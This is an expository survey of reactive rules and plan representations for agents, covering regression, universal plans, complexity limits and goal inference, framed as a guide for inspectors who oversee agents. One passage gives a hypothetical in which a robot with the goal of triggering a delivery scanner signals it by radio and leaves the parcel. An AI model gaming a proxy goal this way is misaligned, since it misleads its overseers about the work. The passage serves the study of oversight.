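An agent's plan shows an inspector what the agent will do if everything goes as expected, but the inspector also needs to know what happens when something goes wrong. The warehouse robot plans to open the door, drive to bay 5, take the parcel and come back. If the parcel slips out of the gripper, the plan has no instruction for what to do next. Reactive rules can fill this gap because they match an action to the current situation, however the robot got into it.

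To convert a plan into rules, a translator needs each action's *preconditions* (the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out) and *effects* (the facts it changes). Suppose the robot can open the door from either side whenever it is next to it. It can drive to the bay or back to the packing station only when the door is open, and it can take the parcel only when it is at the bay with an empty gripper.

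### Working backwards from the goal

The goal is for the robot to be at the packing station with the parcel. The translator starts there and works out what must be true just before the last action, "come back", for the goal to hold just after it. The door must be open, because that is a precondition of the action. The robot must also be holding the parcel already, because the goal requires it and driving does not bring it about. This calculation is called *regression*. If $K$ is the set of facts that should hold after an action $a$, the facts that must hold before it are

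$$R(K,a) = \mathrm{pre}(a) \cup \left(K \setminus \mathrm{eff}(a)\right),$$

provided that the action does not make anything in $K$ false. The result becomes the target for the action before, and so on back to the start of the plan. Each condition, paired with its action, is a rule:

| Order | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the packing station, holding the parcel | Stop |
| 2 | Door open, holding the parcel | Come back |
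| 3 | Door open, at the bay, gripper empty | Take the parcel |
| 4 | Door open, gripper empty | Drive to the bay |
| 5 | Next to the door, gripper empty | Open the door |

The robot reads the list from the top and acts on the first condition that holds. The order matters because a robot at the bay with the door open and its gripper empty meets the conditions for both taking the parcel and driving to the bay. It should choose the action closer to the goal.

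This conversion takes little computation. A plan with $k$ actions gives $k+1$ rules, and each regression step only compares a few short lists of facts. But the rules cover far more situations than the plan, which passes through only five, one before each action and one at the end. The rules depend on only five of the robot's 20 features, so each combination of those five includes $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ situations. At least one rule applies in 24 of the 32 combinations, or 786,432 of the 1,048,576 situations, though some of these can't occur, such as being at the bay and at the packing station at once. For example, the robot takes the parcel again if it slips at the bay, and doesn't stop to open the door if it is already open.

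Errors and omissions in the descriptions of the actions carry over into the rules. If the parcel falls off halfway back, these rules send the robot to bay 5, which is now empty, because nobody listed "the parcel is in its bay" as a precondition of taking it.

Regression can also produce rules the robot doesn't follow, because it finds an action that would lead to the goal, which may not be the action the robot would take. If the robot stores only a plan and carries it out without checking the results, it will come back with an empty gripper after the parcel slips. The rule that has it take the parcel again then doesn't describe its behavior, since the translator derived that rule from the action descriptions alone. An inspector can test for this by pulling the parcel out of the gripper and watching what the robot does.

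### Triangle tables and teleo-reactive programs

Robots have used rules of this kind since the early 1970s. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that stored its plans in a *triangle table*, which records the condition under which each remaining part of a plan will still work. The robot's software looked for the satisfied condition closest to the goal and continued the plan from there. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an early version of this software, which executed only the part of a plan that the task still required.

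Fikes and colleagues also replaced the specific objects in a plan with parameters, so that a plan for one object could be reused for others. The rules in the table above likewise refer to "the bay" instead of "bay 5". Without that parameter, the two rules that mention the bay would each need eight versions, and the list would grow from five rules to 19.

*Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (Nilsson, 1994) developed the idea into a programming language for robots. A *teleo-reactive program* is an ordered list of rules like the one above, but the robot checks the conditions continuously instead of waiting for an action to finish. It keeps driving to the bay only as long as "door open, gripper empty" remains the first true condition on the list. Nilsson calls a list *complete* if at least one condition holds in every situation, and *universal* if it is complete and regression links each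 condition to one higher up. A robot with a universal list always reaches its goal if its sensors and actions never fail, and occasional failures only delay it.

This format lets an inspector use software, given descriptions of the actions, to check the regression links one rule at a time. Watching the robot is less informative, because a faulty rule may do no harm as long as other rules put the robot back on course. Nilsson found programs in this format hard to debug because they often worked rather well even when they contained mistakes. An overseer who sees the robot succeed should therefore not conclude that every rule is correct.

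Some mistakes come from conditions that are too strict. If a programmer adds "next to the door" to the conditions for driving to the bay, the condition becomes false as soon as the robot drives off, and the robot stops. Regression avoids this mistake because it includes only the facts that the rest of the plan needs.

The method is still in use. A blog post named after the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, announces a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The post reports that regression and replacing objects with parameters can still produce policies that beat the state of the art in planning. This is the researchers' own assessment, and they call the post an advert for their paper.

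### Covering every situation

None of the robot's five rules applies if the door is shut and the robot is away from it with an empty gripper, or if the door shuts while the robot is bringing the parcel back. Two more rules, derived by the same method, close these gaps. One has the robot open the door if the robot is next to the door and holding the parcel. The other goes at the bottom of the list and has the robot drive to the door whenever no other rule applies. If the robot can always reach the door, the seven rules get it to its goal from all 1,048,576 situations.

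The result is a *universal plan*, a term from Schoppers's *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987). An ordinary planning problem specifies a starting state and a goal. Schoppers specified only the goal and had a planner work out in advance a suitable reaction to whatever the environment might do. One universal plan therefore stands for all the ordinary plans that lead to the goal.

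A universal plan need not be efficient. If the robot is already outside with the parcel when the door shuts, the seven rules make it open the door before going to the packing station. The robot still reaches the goal, but a planner would have found a shorter way.

Seven rules cover a million situations, but this large a reduction depends on how simple the example is. In 1989, *AI Magazine* published a debate about whether similar reductions are likely in general.

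### Ginsberg's counting argument

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued that they are not. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions and asked how large an electronic circuit would have to be to compute it. With $n$ yes/no sensors there are $2^n$ situations. If the robot has $a$ actions, each of which it can switch on or off, there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ different universal plans. But there are at most

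$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$$

circuits with $g$ gates, because each gate has two inputs and is one of 16 types, and each gate input and each action can be connected to any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. There are far more plans than small circuits, so most plans need large circuits.

By this formula, nearly all universal plans for the robot's 20 features and a single on/off action need more than 30,000 gates. With 40 features, they need more than 15 billion. Ginsberg concluded that plan size grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and that a robot would need to do some of its planning when it acts. A rough plan doesn't help much, since even a circuit that determines only whether to act is usually this large.

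The counting is sound, but it applies to functions picked at random, and a robot's behaviour should not be random. Ginsberg recognised that a useful universal plan might be much smaller than average, but argued that supporters of the method had to show that it would be. He doubted that they could, because sensible behaviour can depend on many details. If a baby keeps moving the blocks that someone is trying to stack, that person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice may depend on whose baby it is.

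He also noticed that a computer running a planner is a collection of gates, so his argument might seem to rule out planning too. He replied that people do work out what to do, and that programs might do the same as long as the world behaves predictably. This answer weakens his case, since a predictable world might also allow short rules.

### The replies of Schoppers and Chapman

Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) described universal plans as a *cache*, a store of answers worked out in advance. A cache takes up space but reduces the average time needed to choose a response. He thought that storing everything and storing nothing were both undesirable, and defended using more space. This justifies storing some rules, but doesn't show that a complete set would fit. Ginsberg had already accepted that it can be practical to plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies.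 In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished the rule sets he objected to, which specify an action for every situation, from those that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

Five years later, Schoppers (1994) gave a stronger reply in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*. He pointed out that the counting argument assumes independent sensors, which real sensors rarely are. In the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, $N$ blocks give about $N^N$ situations, but his universal plans grew only in proportion to $N^3$. For nine blocks, $N^N$ is 387,420,489 and $N^3$ is 729, though the actual plan may be several times larger than 729 because $N^3$ is only a growth rate. He attributed the difference to variables, which let one rule apply to any block. A complete rule set can therefore be small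 in at least one well-studied domain.

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) answered the counting argument with a working program. He first observed that the same argument would prove vision impossible, because a function of all the pixels in an image would usually need an exponentially large circuit, yet vision works because images have structure. He then turned to a problem Ginsberg had offered as too hard for universal plans, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can stand in more than $9! = 362{,}880$ arrangements. Chapman's program, Blockhead, could copy any stack of lettered blocks using a decision-making circuit of 152 gates. He demonstrated it on a problem with 45 blocks and about $10^{56}$ arrangements.

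Blockhead keeps track of a few places in the scene with movable markers. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy and looks for another block with the same letter. If anything is on top of that block, Blockhead moves the obstruction to the table without recording what it was. Then it puts the block in place, moves the first marker up one block, and repeats until the stack is copied. The circuit is small because Blockhead ignores nearly everything in the scene.

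Chapman refuted the claim that this particular problem requires a huge circuit, but Blockhead is not a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense. The positions of the markers are a form of memory, so Blockhead can act differently on two occasions when the scene looks the same. The count of 152 gates also excludes the visual system, which did much of the processing and, to make programming easier, read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation's data. Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution to the problem relied on sensors designed specifically for it. Blockhead's visual operations are more general, but an inspector still could not predict its next move from the circuit diagram alone. They would also need to know where the markers were and how the visual system moved them.

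The debate therefore did not settle the main question of whether realistic planning problems need small universal plans or enormous ones. Knowing that some universal plans are small and that most mathematically possible ones are enormous is not enough to answer it.

### Small, fast and complete

Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, gave a more precise answer. They consider rule sets that are *sound*, which means that every action they select is one the agent can carry out, and that they report success exactly when the agent has reached its goal. The rules can also report that they cannot handle a situation. A sound rule set may then meet up to three conditions of completeness:

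- *Acceptance-completeness*: from any situation where the goal is achievable, an agent that follows the rules achieves it in a finite number of steps.
- *Rejection-completeness*: from any situation where the goal is not achievable, the rules report failure after a finite number of steps.
- *Strong rejection-completeness*: the rules report failure immediately in such situations, before the agent does anything.

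A useful rule set must at least be acceptance-complete, since even rules that always report failure are rejection-complete. The strong condition matters because an agent that acts before giving up may hurt its chances of achieving another goal. For example, a robot that drives into a dead end before discovering that it cannot get the parcel may be unable to do its next job.

Jonsson and Bäckström proved that rule sets of polynomial size that run in polynomial time cannot always be acceptance-complete, unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy is an endless series of classes of increasingly hard problems, built on NP. It collapses if all the classes above some level are the same, but most complexity theorists believe that the classes are different.

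The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a planning problem. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every statement in a list, where a typical statement is "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". No known method solves every such puzzle quickly. In the planning problem, a robot faces a panel with a switch for each of the $n$ variables and a lamp for each of the $8n^3$ possible statements. Each switch starts in neutral, and the robot can set it once, to true or false. The robot can light a lamp if the switches make one part of its statement true. Its goal is to have every lamp lit.

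To pose a puzzle, someone starts the robot with every lamp lit except those for the puzzle's statements. The robot can then reach its goal if and only if the puzzle has a solution. It can never undo an action, so it must finish within $8n^3 + 2n$ steps, which is 8,020 steps for ten variables.

If a small, fast and acceptance-complete rule set existed for every size of panel, a computer could solve any puzzle in polynomial time by simulating the robot and following the rules until they reported success or failure. The rules would report success whenever the puzzle had a solution, because they are acceptance-complete, and only then, because they are sound. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that the existence of one such small set of instructions for each puzzle size would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. It would not quite prove that P = NP, because finding the right rule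 set for each size might take an enormous amount of work.

The theorem therefore applies however much work goes into finding the rules and whatever notation they use, including the variables that Schoppers relied on. It also doesn't depend on plans being long or complicated. In the panel problem, every plan is reasonably short, no action undoes another, and no action has more than two preconditions. But because the theorem concerns a family of problems of growing size, it doesn't rule out a small, fast and complete rule set for a particular robot, such as the seven rules above.

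### Giving up either size or speed

Dropping either limit makes even the strongest form of completeness easy to achieve. Without the limit on size, the translator can work out the best first action for every situation and store the answers in a decision tree. The warehouse robot would find its next action after 20 yes/no questions, but the tree would have 1,048,576 endpoints.

Without the time limit, the rule set can be a planner that finds a shortest plan from the current situation, outputs that plan's first action, and replans after the robot carries it out. The same short program works for every problem. It needs only modest memory because it can examine a plan one action at a time without storing all of it, but it may take exponentially long to choose an action.

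The planner has to find shortest plans, not just valid ones. Suppose the robot wants to open a door near a light switch. When the light is on, the planner proposes turning it off and then opening the door, and when the light is off, it proposes turning it on first. Both plans work, but a robot that replans after every action will flick the switch forever. Jonsson and Bäckström give an abstract version of this example. When a shortest plan can be found quickly, the planner satisfies all the requirements at once. Jonsson and Bäckström left open what happens when some plan can be found quickly but a shortest one cannot.

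Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, tried a different compromise and let the rules make random choices. These rules still could not handle every planning problem efficiently, but Jonsson et al. proved that small, fast rule sets that are complete in a probabilistic sense exist for a restricted class of problems. Finding plans within this class is still as hard as planning in general. In their experiments, neither their randomised planner nor a conventional one was consistently faster. Because the rules make random choices, an inspector may no longer be able to predict the agent's next action, even with a perfect copy of them.

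### Rules that depend on what the agent knows

The rules discussed so far depend on facts about the world. A *knowledge-based program* can also depend on what the agent knows, with instructions such as "if you don't know whether the door is locked, check it". *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) compares such programs with *standard policies*, which branch only on the agent's most recent observation.

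One of their examples is a machine with three components. The agent knows that component 1 works exactly when components 2 and 3 both work, and that at least one of those two is broken. The knowledge-based program goes through the components in order and applies the same two instructions to each: test the component if you don't know whether it works, and repair it if you know that it is broken. The equivalent standard policy is:

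1. Repair component 1 and test component 2.
2. If component 2 is broken, repair it, test component 3, and repair that too if it is broken.
3. If component 2 works, repair component 3.

In the last instruction, the agent repairs component 3 without testing it because it can infer that component 3 is broken, since component 2 works and at least one of them does not. The instruction looks like a mistake because whoever wrote the standard policy made this inference in advance and left it out. The knowledge-based program is easier to understand, and it still works if the agent starts with different information. But to predict what the agent will do, an inspector has to make the same inferences as the agent.

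For any given starting knowledge, every knowledge-based program has an equivalent standard policy, but the policy can be exponentially longer. Lang and Zanuttini prove this difference in length for programs without loops by assuming a conjecture closely related to the one about the polynomial hierarchy, and for programs with loops without that assumption. An agent that tracks $n$ yes/no facts may be in any of $2^n$ situations, and its knowledge is the set of situations it considers possible. There are about $2^{2^n}$ such sets. A short knowledge-based program with loops can use them as memory and run for $2^{2^n}-1$ steps before it stops, which is more than four billion steps for $n = 5$. A short standard policy has far fewer distinct states, so if it ran that long, it would have to repeat a state and would then never stop.

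Short knowledge-based programs save space but take longer to run, because the agent has to reason whenever it reaches a branch. They can also be very hard to find. Even deciding whether one exists within a given length limit may take exponential memory with the best general methods.

### Choosing a rule set for an inspector

A rule set can be small, fast to consult or complete, but in general it cannot be all three. For the warehouse robot, an inspector might choose between these formats:

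| Format | Size | Work to find the next action | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree for every situation | 1,048,576 endpoints | 20 yes/no questions | Complete |
| Planner that starts again at every step | Small | May be exponential | Complete |
| Rules derived from one plan | One rule per action, plus one | One pass through a short list | Partial |
| Knowledge-based program | Often small | Logical reasoning at each branch | Can be complete |

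The short list of rules derived from a plan is usually best for a person, and a model checker may be able to use the decision tree. If an overseer needs a guarantee about every situation and the tree is too large, a program can run the planner on the situations of greatest concern, but running it on every situation may take too long.

If the rules are incomplete, the translator should mark the gaps. Ginsberg noted that an agent with partial rules can recognise the situations they don't cover only if someone has labelled those situations explicitly, for example with an instruction to call a planner. An inspector also needs such labels, for example "No rule applies if the door shuts behind the robot". If the translator instead fills a gap with a plausible default action, it hides the gap from the inspector and may invent a rule the agent doesn't have.

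An agent may still fail to reach its goal even if its rule always gives it an instruction. Saribatur and Eiter (2016), in *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, describe a robot that searches for a missing person by always moving to the farthest reachable point it can see. On a three-by-three grid, the robot finds the person in some layouts. In others, it goes back and forth between two corners forever, and in one layout the outcome depends on which of two equally distant points it picks. The rule is easy to understand, but understanding it isn't enough to know whether it works. Saribatur and Eiter propose checking it by computer across all possible layouts, and treating situations that look the same to the robot as one, which can greatly reduce the number of cases.

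## Recovering plans and goals from reactive rules

An inspector can recover a plan from an agent's reactive rules by simulation. They pick a starting situation, look up the action that the rules select, work out what that action changes, and repeat until the selected action is "stop". If the warehouse robot starts next to the shut door with an empty gripper, this returns the original four-step plan.

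To work out what an action changes, an inspector needs a model of the world, which the rules do not contain. The rule for opening the door specifies when the robot opens it, but not that the door is open afterwards. If the real door sometimes swings shut and the inspector's model omits this, the simulated plan will include opening the door once, when the robot may have to open it twice.

Each simulation also covers only one starting situation. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson's *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* describes a set of reactive rules as a store of plans, with exactly one action sequence for each starting situation. The robot's seven rules cover 1,048,576 situations, but the possible ones lead to only eight different plans if nothing goes wrong. The longest has five actions, so an inspector could read all eight in a minute. With other short rule sets, the plans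 would take too long for anyone to read in full.

### A billion steps from thirty rules

Bäckström and Jonsson (2014; first published in 2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, use a binary counter as an example. It has $n$ binary digits and $n$ actions. Action $i$ is possible when digit $i$ is 0 and every digit to its right is 1, and it sets digit $i$ to 1 and the digits to its right to 0. Only one action is ever possible at a time, so the preconditions also serve as reactive rules. With five digits, some of the steps are:

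| Count | Digits | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000 | 1 |
| 1 | 00001 | 2 |
| 2 | 00010 | 1 |
| 3 | 00011 | 3 |
| 7 | 00111 | 4 |
| 15 | 01111 | 5 |
| 30 | 11110 | 1 |
| 31 | 11111 | None |

Counting from 0 to 16 uses rules 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 5. The remaining 15 steps repeat the first 15, which makes 31 in total. In general, $n$ rules generate a plan of $2^n - 1$ steps, so 30 rules generate 1,073,741,823 steps. At one step per second, reading that plan would take 34 years.

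The repetition makes it possible to write this plan much more briefly with *macros*, which are named sequences of actions and other macros. If $a_i$ is the action of rule $i$, the definitions are

$$M_1 = a_1, \qquad M_i = M_{i-1},\, a_i,\, M_{i-1}.$$

$M_5$ expands to the 31 steps above. The billion-step plan needs 30 definitions with 88 entries in total.

A program can find any step without expanding the macros. To find step 1,000,000 of $M_{30}$, it first calculates the length of every macro. The middle step of $M_{30}$ is number 536,870,912, so step 1,000,000 lies in the first copy of $M_{29}$. The program then searches $M_{29}$ the same way, and needs at most 30 comparisons in total to find that the step uses rule 7.

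Macros also make the plan easy to check. Bäckström and colleagues treat each macro as a single action with combined preconditions and effects. $M_i$ requires the last $i$ digits to be 0 and leaves them all at 1. A program can confirm this for $M_2$ from $M_1$, $M_3$ from $M_2$, and so on, so it can verify a plan of a billion steps with 30 small checks.

### Plans that do not compress

Most long plans lack such a pattern. Bäckström and Jonsson add one more yes/no variable to the counter, which could represent a lamp the agent turns on or off at every step. The lamp doesn't affect the counting, so each step doubles the number of valid plans. With five digits, there are $2^{31}$ (about 2.1 billion) plans of 31 steps each. With 30 digits, numbering the plans takes 1,073,741,823 bits per plan, or about 134 megabytes. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that the share of these plans with a description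 of polynomial size tends to zero as the counter grows. The result holds for every notation and does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

An inspector may not mind which valid plan they get, but looking for one that compresses well, such as the plan that always leaves the lamp off, is unlikely to work in every case. Bäckström and Jonsson construct planning problems from the 3SAT puzzles described earlier. The first action of every plan commits the agent to proving either that the puzzle has a solution or that it has none, and the agent can reach its goal only if it chose correctly. Anyone who could quickly look up the first action of a valid plan could therefore quickly tell whether the puzzle has a solution. No general method can find that action quickly for all solvable planning problems unless P = NP.

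Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some solvable problems have no plan with a compact description from which a program can quickly retrieve any given step. This holds even if each problem gets its own description and the time to find it is unlimited. These problems have no compact macro plan either.

Bäckström and Jonsson left open whether every solvable problem has a plan with a compact description that produces the steps quickly and in order. Even such a description might be useless to an inspector. For worlds where the agent can undo every action, they give a program that produces each step quickly by printing pairs of actions that cancel each other out while an ordinary planner works in the background.

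Converting between rules and macros can also fail in both directions. Bäckström and colleagues prove that, again assuming the hierarchy does not collapse, no efficient method turns every compact rule set into compact macro plans. In the other direction, problems such as the panel of switches and lamps have a short plan from every solvable start but no rule set that is small, fast and complete.

For human readers, Bäckström and Jonsson suggest grouping actions by their function. When a puzzle has no solution, nearly the whole plan alternates between advancing a counter and checking that some statement is false. With the labels "advance" and "check", a reader can understand the plan as a loop. The labels omit which statement was false each time, and choosing them requires knowing what each action is for.

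### What a simulated plan leaves out

The rules do not show why the actions come in a particular order. Suppose the robot turns on its headlamp before opening the door. It might need the light to find the handle, or the planner might have ordered the two actions that way by chance. The simulated plan is the same in both cases. An inspector with full descriptions of the actions could tell which is true by checking whether light is a precondition of opening the door.

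Alternatives that the planner rejected are harder to recover. If it rejected a shorter route because people work there, the rules contain only the longer route. An overseer who sees the detour cannot tell whether it is a safety measure or a mistake, and might switch the agent to the shorter route.

The rules can leave the goal ambiguous, even though it looks easier to recover because the robot's first rule is to stop when it is at the packing station with the parcel. Suppose a scanner at the station registers a delivery whenever the robot is there with the parcel. Planners with the goals "bring the parcel to the station" and "make the scanner register a delivery" would produce the same rules, because both goals are achieved in exactly the same situations. The difference would matter if engineers gave the robot a radio that could trigger the scanner and then ran the planner again. The robot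 would still fetch the parcel under the first goal, but under the second it could send a signal and leave the parcel in its bay.

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is an attempt to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. It represents the goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation, and assumes that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Two of their three algorithms are for an observer who knows the entire policy, as an inspector who has the agent's rules does.

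Let $R$ be the list of rewards, $P_\pi$ the table of probabilities of moving from one situation to another under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The total reward from each starting situation satisfies $V_\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V_\pi$, so $V_\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The observed policy $\pi^*$ is optimal if, for every other policy $\pi$ and every starting situation,

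$$(I - \gamma P_{\pi^*})^{-1}R \ge (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R.$$

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this, because both sides are then zero, and it makes every policy optimal. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from a university course, explains that researchers therefore add a second objective to choose among the solutions. For example, maximum-margin methods look for a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but it cannot distinguish the goal of delivering the parcel from that of triggering the scanner, since both assign the same rewards to the same situations.

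Further observations can sometimes distinguish them. If the robot makes a new plan for each job, an overseer could tell it that the scanner is switched off and see whether it still fetches the parcel. The experiment would reveal nothing about a robot that follows fixed rules, which would fetch the parcel either way because none of its rules depends on the scanner.

Such experiments also assume that the agent is good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens without that assumption. The observer then has to infer both a reward function and a *planner*, here meaning whatever procedure turns rewards into behaviour. Very different pairs can explain the same robot:

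| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses the actions that earn the most | +1 for delivering the parcel |
| Chooses the actions that earn the least | −1 for delivering the parcel |
| Ignores the reward and does what the robot does | Any |

Armstrong and Mindermann's paper includes the case in the second row, where the reward is the exact opposite of the true one. Observing the robot in more environments does not help choose between the three pairs, because they all predict the same behaviour everywhere. But the choice matters a great deal to someone who wants to build a second robot with the same goal. If they chose the second row and built a robot that maximises its reward, that robot would avoid delivering parcels.

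Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough. The shortest program that reproduces the robot's behaviour becomes the pair in the third row if we add a line that accepts a reward function and ignores it. No other pair can be much shorter, since running any of them also reproduces the behaviour.

This argument may prove too much. One could also write a "law of physics" that has the universe's entire history built in and does not depend on its initial state. Such a law would need to be only slightly longer than the real laws and initial state together, yet physicists do not take it seriously. Perhaps a slight advantage in simplicity is enough to favour the true explanation, or perhaps physicists also assume something about what a law should look like.

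Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding simple "normative" assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. For example, an observer might assume that the agent succeeds more often than it fails, which would rule out the second row. Their paper is about human preferences, and nobody can read a person's planner. Engineers can often read a conventional robot's planner, and if they find that it maximises reward, only the first row is left. They still would not know whether the reward is for the parcel or the scanner. A neural network trained to output actions may have no separate planner to read.

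### Keeping the goal and the reasons

Designers can avoid this problem by storing the goal and the reasons when the planner produces the rules. Regression already calculates some of the reasons. For example, it includes "open the door" because driving to the bay requires an open door, and the planner can save that fact beside the rule with almost no extra work. The planner can also save the routes it rejected and why, though this list may be long.

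A stored reason is useful only if the planner used it. An inspector can check this for the goal with an intervention test, by changing the stored goal and rerunning the planner. If the rules should change but don't, the planner may not be using the stored goal.

Once a record exists, someone has to decide how much of it to show. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, let the agent choose which steps of its plan to mention. The agent has a model of itself and a second model, with the same structure, of what an observer believes about it. For each message $o$ that it could send, it calculates how probable its real plan $\pi_R$ and beliefs $b_R$ would then seem to the observer, and chooses

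$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_o \log P^H(\pi_R, b_R \mid o),$$

where $P^H$ is the probability in the observer's model. This is the message with the greatest information gain. If the observer thinks that the warehouse robot is equally likely to visit any of the eight bays, "open the door" provides no information, because all eight plans include it. "Drive to bay 5" identifies the plan and provides 3 bits.

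In a user study, participants guessed a robot's goal after hearing some of its planned actions. They needed far fewer actions when the robot chose the most informative ones than when it listed its actions in forward or reverse order. Persiani and Hellström do not report how many people took part in their summary of the study. In their numerical experiments, the most informative actions were usually those that directly brought about part of the goal.

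The method compares every possible selection of steps, so the computation required rises quickly. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 steps from a plan of 20, and more than 10 billion ways to choose 10 from 50. The method can also omit something important if its model of the observer is wrong. For example, if all eight plans cross an aisle where people walk, and the model wrongly includes this in what the observer already knows, crossing the aisle has no information gain and the observer would not find out about it.

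Persiani and Hellström also tried making the behaviour itself easier to interpret. They trained agents to pass through tunnels with patches of different colours, each agent preferring one colour, and then rewarded an agent for choosing actions that set it apart from the others. At the strongest setting, their measure of how well the actions revealed the agent's preference rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the share of tunnels it completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. A separate report from the agent avoids this drop because the agent can act as before.

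### A plan with several readable versions

*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for plans that combine many calls to language models. Every step specifies its result (such as a summary), the operation that produces it (summarising), and its inputs (a document). The software gives each step only its listed inputs and assigns it a number, such as 1.2.3, that marks its place in the plan. An inspector can therefore see which later result a step contributes to, which a simulated sequence of actions would not show.

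A plan's author writes a rough draft, and a compiler converts it into a formal version, an English version for reviewers, and finally data files that the software can run. Another program can convert the data files back into the formal version. Guan and colleagues state that no information is lost between the versions. This may be true of the formal version and the data files, but the English version leaves out the formal markers, and the paper does not describe a way to rebuild the formal version from the English alone. A reviewer could approve a correct English description and miss an error that appears only in the formal version.

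The evidence so far is mostly about whether the system runs. It carried out a 50-step plan for its own compiler and added numbers of up to 150 digits without error. Ordinary program code did the additions, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well people understand the plans. Guan and colleagues have not yet tested that understanding with users or compared the system with its competitors. They point out that the compiler checks a plan's structure, not whether the plan does what its author intended.

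NormCode works only for plans that someone writes in it, so it cannot recover the reasons behind an existing set of rules. When a step calls a language model, the record contains the model's input and output but not the computation that connects them.

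## Extracting decision trees and programs from a neural policy

When an agent's policy is a neural network, an inspector has no stored rules to simulate or planner to read. The warehouse robot's learned controller computes an action arithmetically from the 20 features and the bay number. Each *unit* multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In a *ReLU* network, a common design, the unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. No single weight means "if the door is shut, open it", because most weights affect most decisions.

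An inspector who wants rules can convert the network into an exactly equivalent decision tree, or train a small tree or program to imitate the network and accept some errors.

### Writing the network out exactly

A ReLU unit is either on or off. If we know which units are on, we can delete the others and reduce the network to one linear formula for each output. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, uses this to build a decision tree. Each decision node tests whether one unit's sum is above zero, starting with the first unit and continuing through the layers. Each leaf holds the linear formulas for one pattern of on and off units. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) includes a proof that, for networks with one output, such a tree gives the same output as the network for every input.

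The tree can have $2^d$ endpoints for $d$ hidden units. A network with 20 units can need 1,048,576 endpoints, as many as there are rows in the robot's full table for one destination. With 64 units, the maximum is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) found the same ratio in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* by designing networks in which $M$ units represent a tree with $2^M$ endpoints.

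Some branches are impossible because the answers that lead to them contradict each other. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 endpoints, but only five remained after pruning:

| Range of $x$ | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | $-3.67x - 3.22$ |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | $-1.00x - 0.12$ |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | $2.37x - 0.50$ |
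| 0.32 to 1 | $0.55x + 0.09$ |
| Above 1 | $3.47x - 2.83$ |

A person can see from this table that the network has not learned the symmetry of squares, $(-x)^2 = x^2$. It outputs a negative number for $x = 0$ and about 32 instead of 100 for $x = 10$, which is far outside its training range.

A larger network may not shrink this much. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by building only the branches that at least one example in a data set reaches. Extrapolating from smaller networks, they estimate that converting 10,000 hidden units would take between 3 and 30 minutes and between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. An earlier exact method would need about $6 \times 10^{49}$ years. But the resulting tree has no branch for an activation pattern that the data never produced, unless someone adds it later. An overseer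 may care most about those situations, since nobody has seen the agent handle them.

The questions are also hard to read. Each one tests whether a weighted sum of all the features (0.8 times one, minus 1.3 times another, and so on) is greater than zero, rather than something simple like "is the door open?" Monke and colleagues accept that such trees may be too complex to understand, and use them mainly to calculate how much each feature contributed to the output.

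### Training a tree to imitate the network

A tree that people can read has to be small and test one feature at a time, so it can usually only approximate the network. The simplest way to get one is *behaviour cloning*, which means recording what the network does in many situations and fitting a tree to the record. But once the tree controls the robot, its first mistake may take the robot somewhere the network would never have gone, such as a gap between two shelves, and the record contains no examples from there. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found that behaviour cloning did worse on simple control tasks and simulated robots than DAgger, a method that also collects examples from the imitator's own runs.

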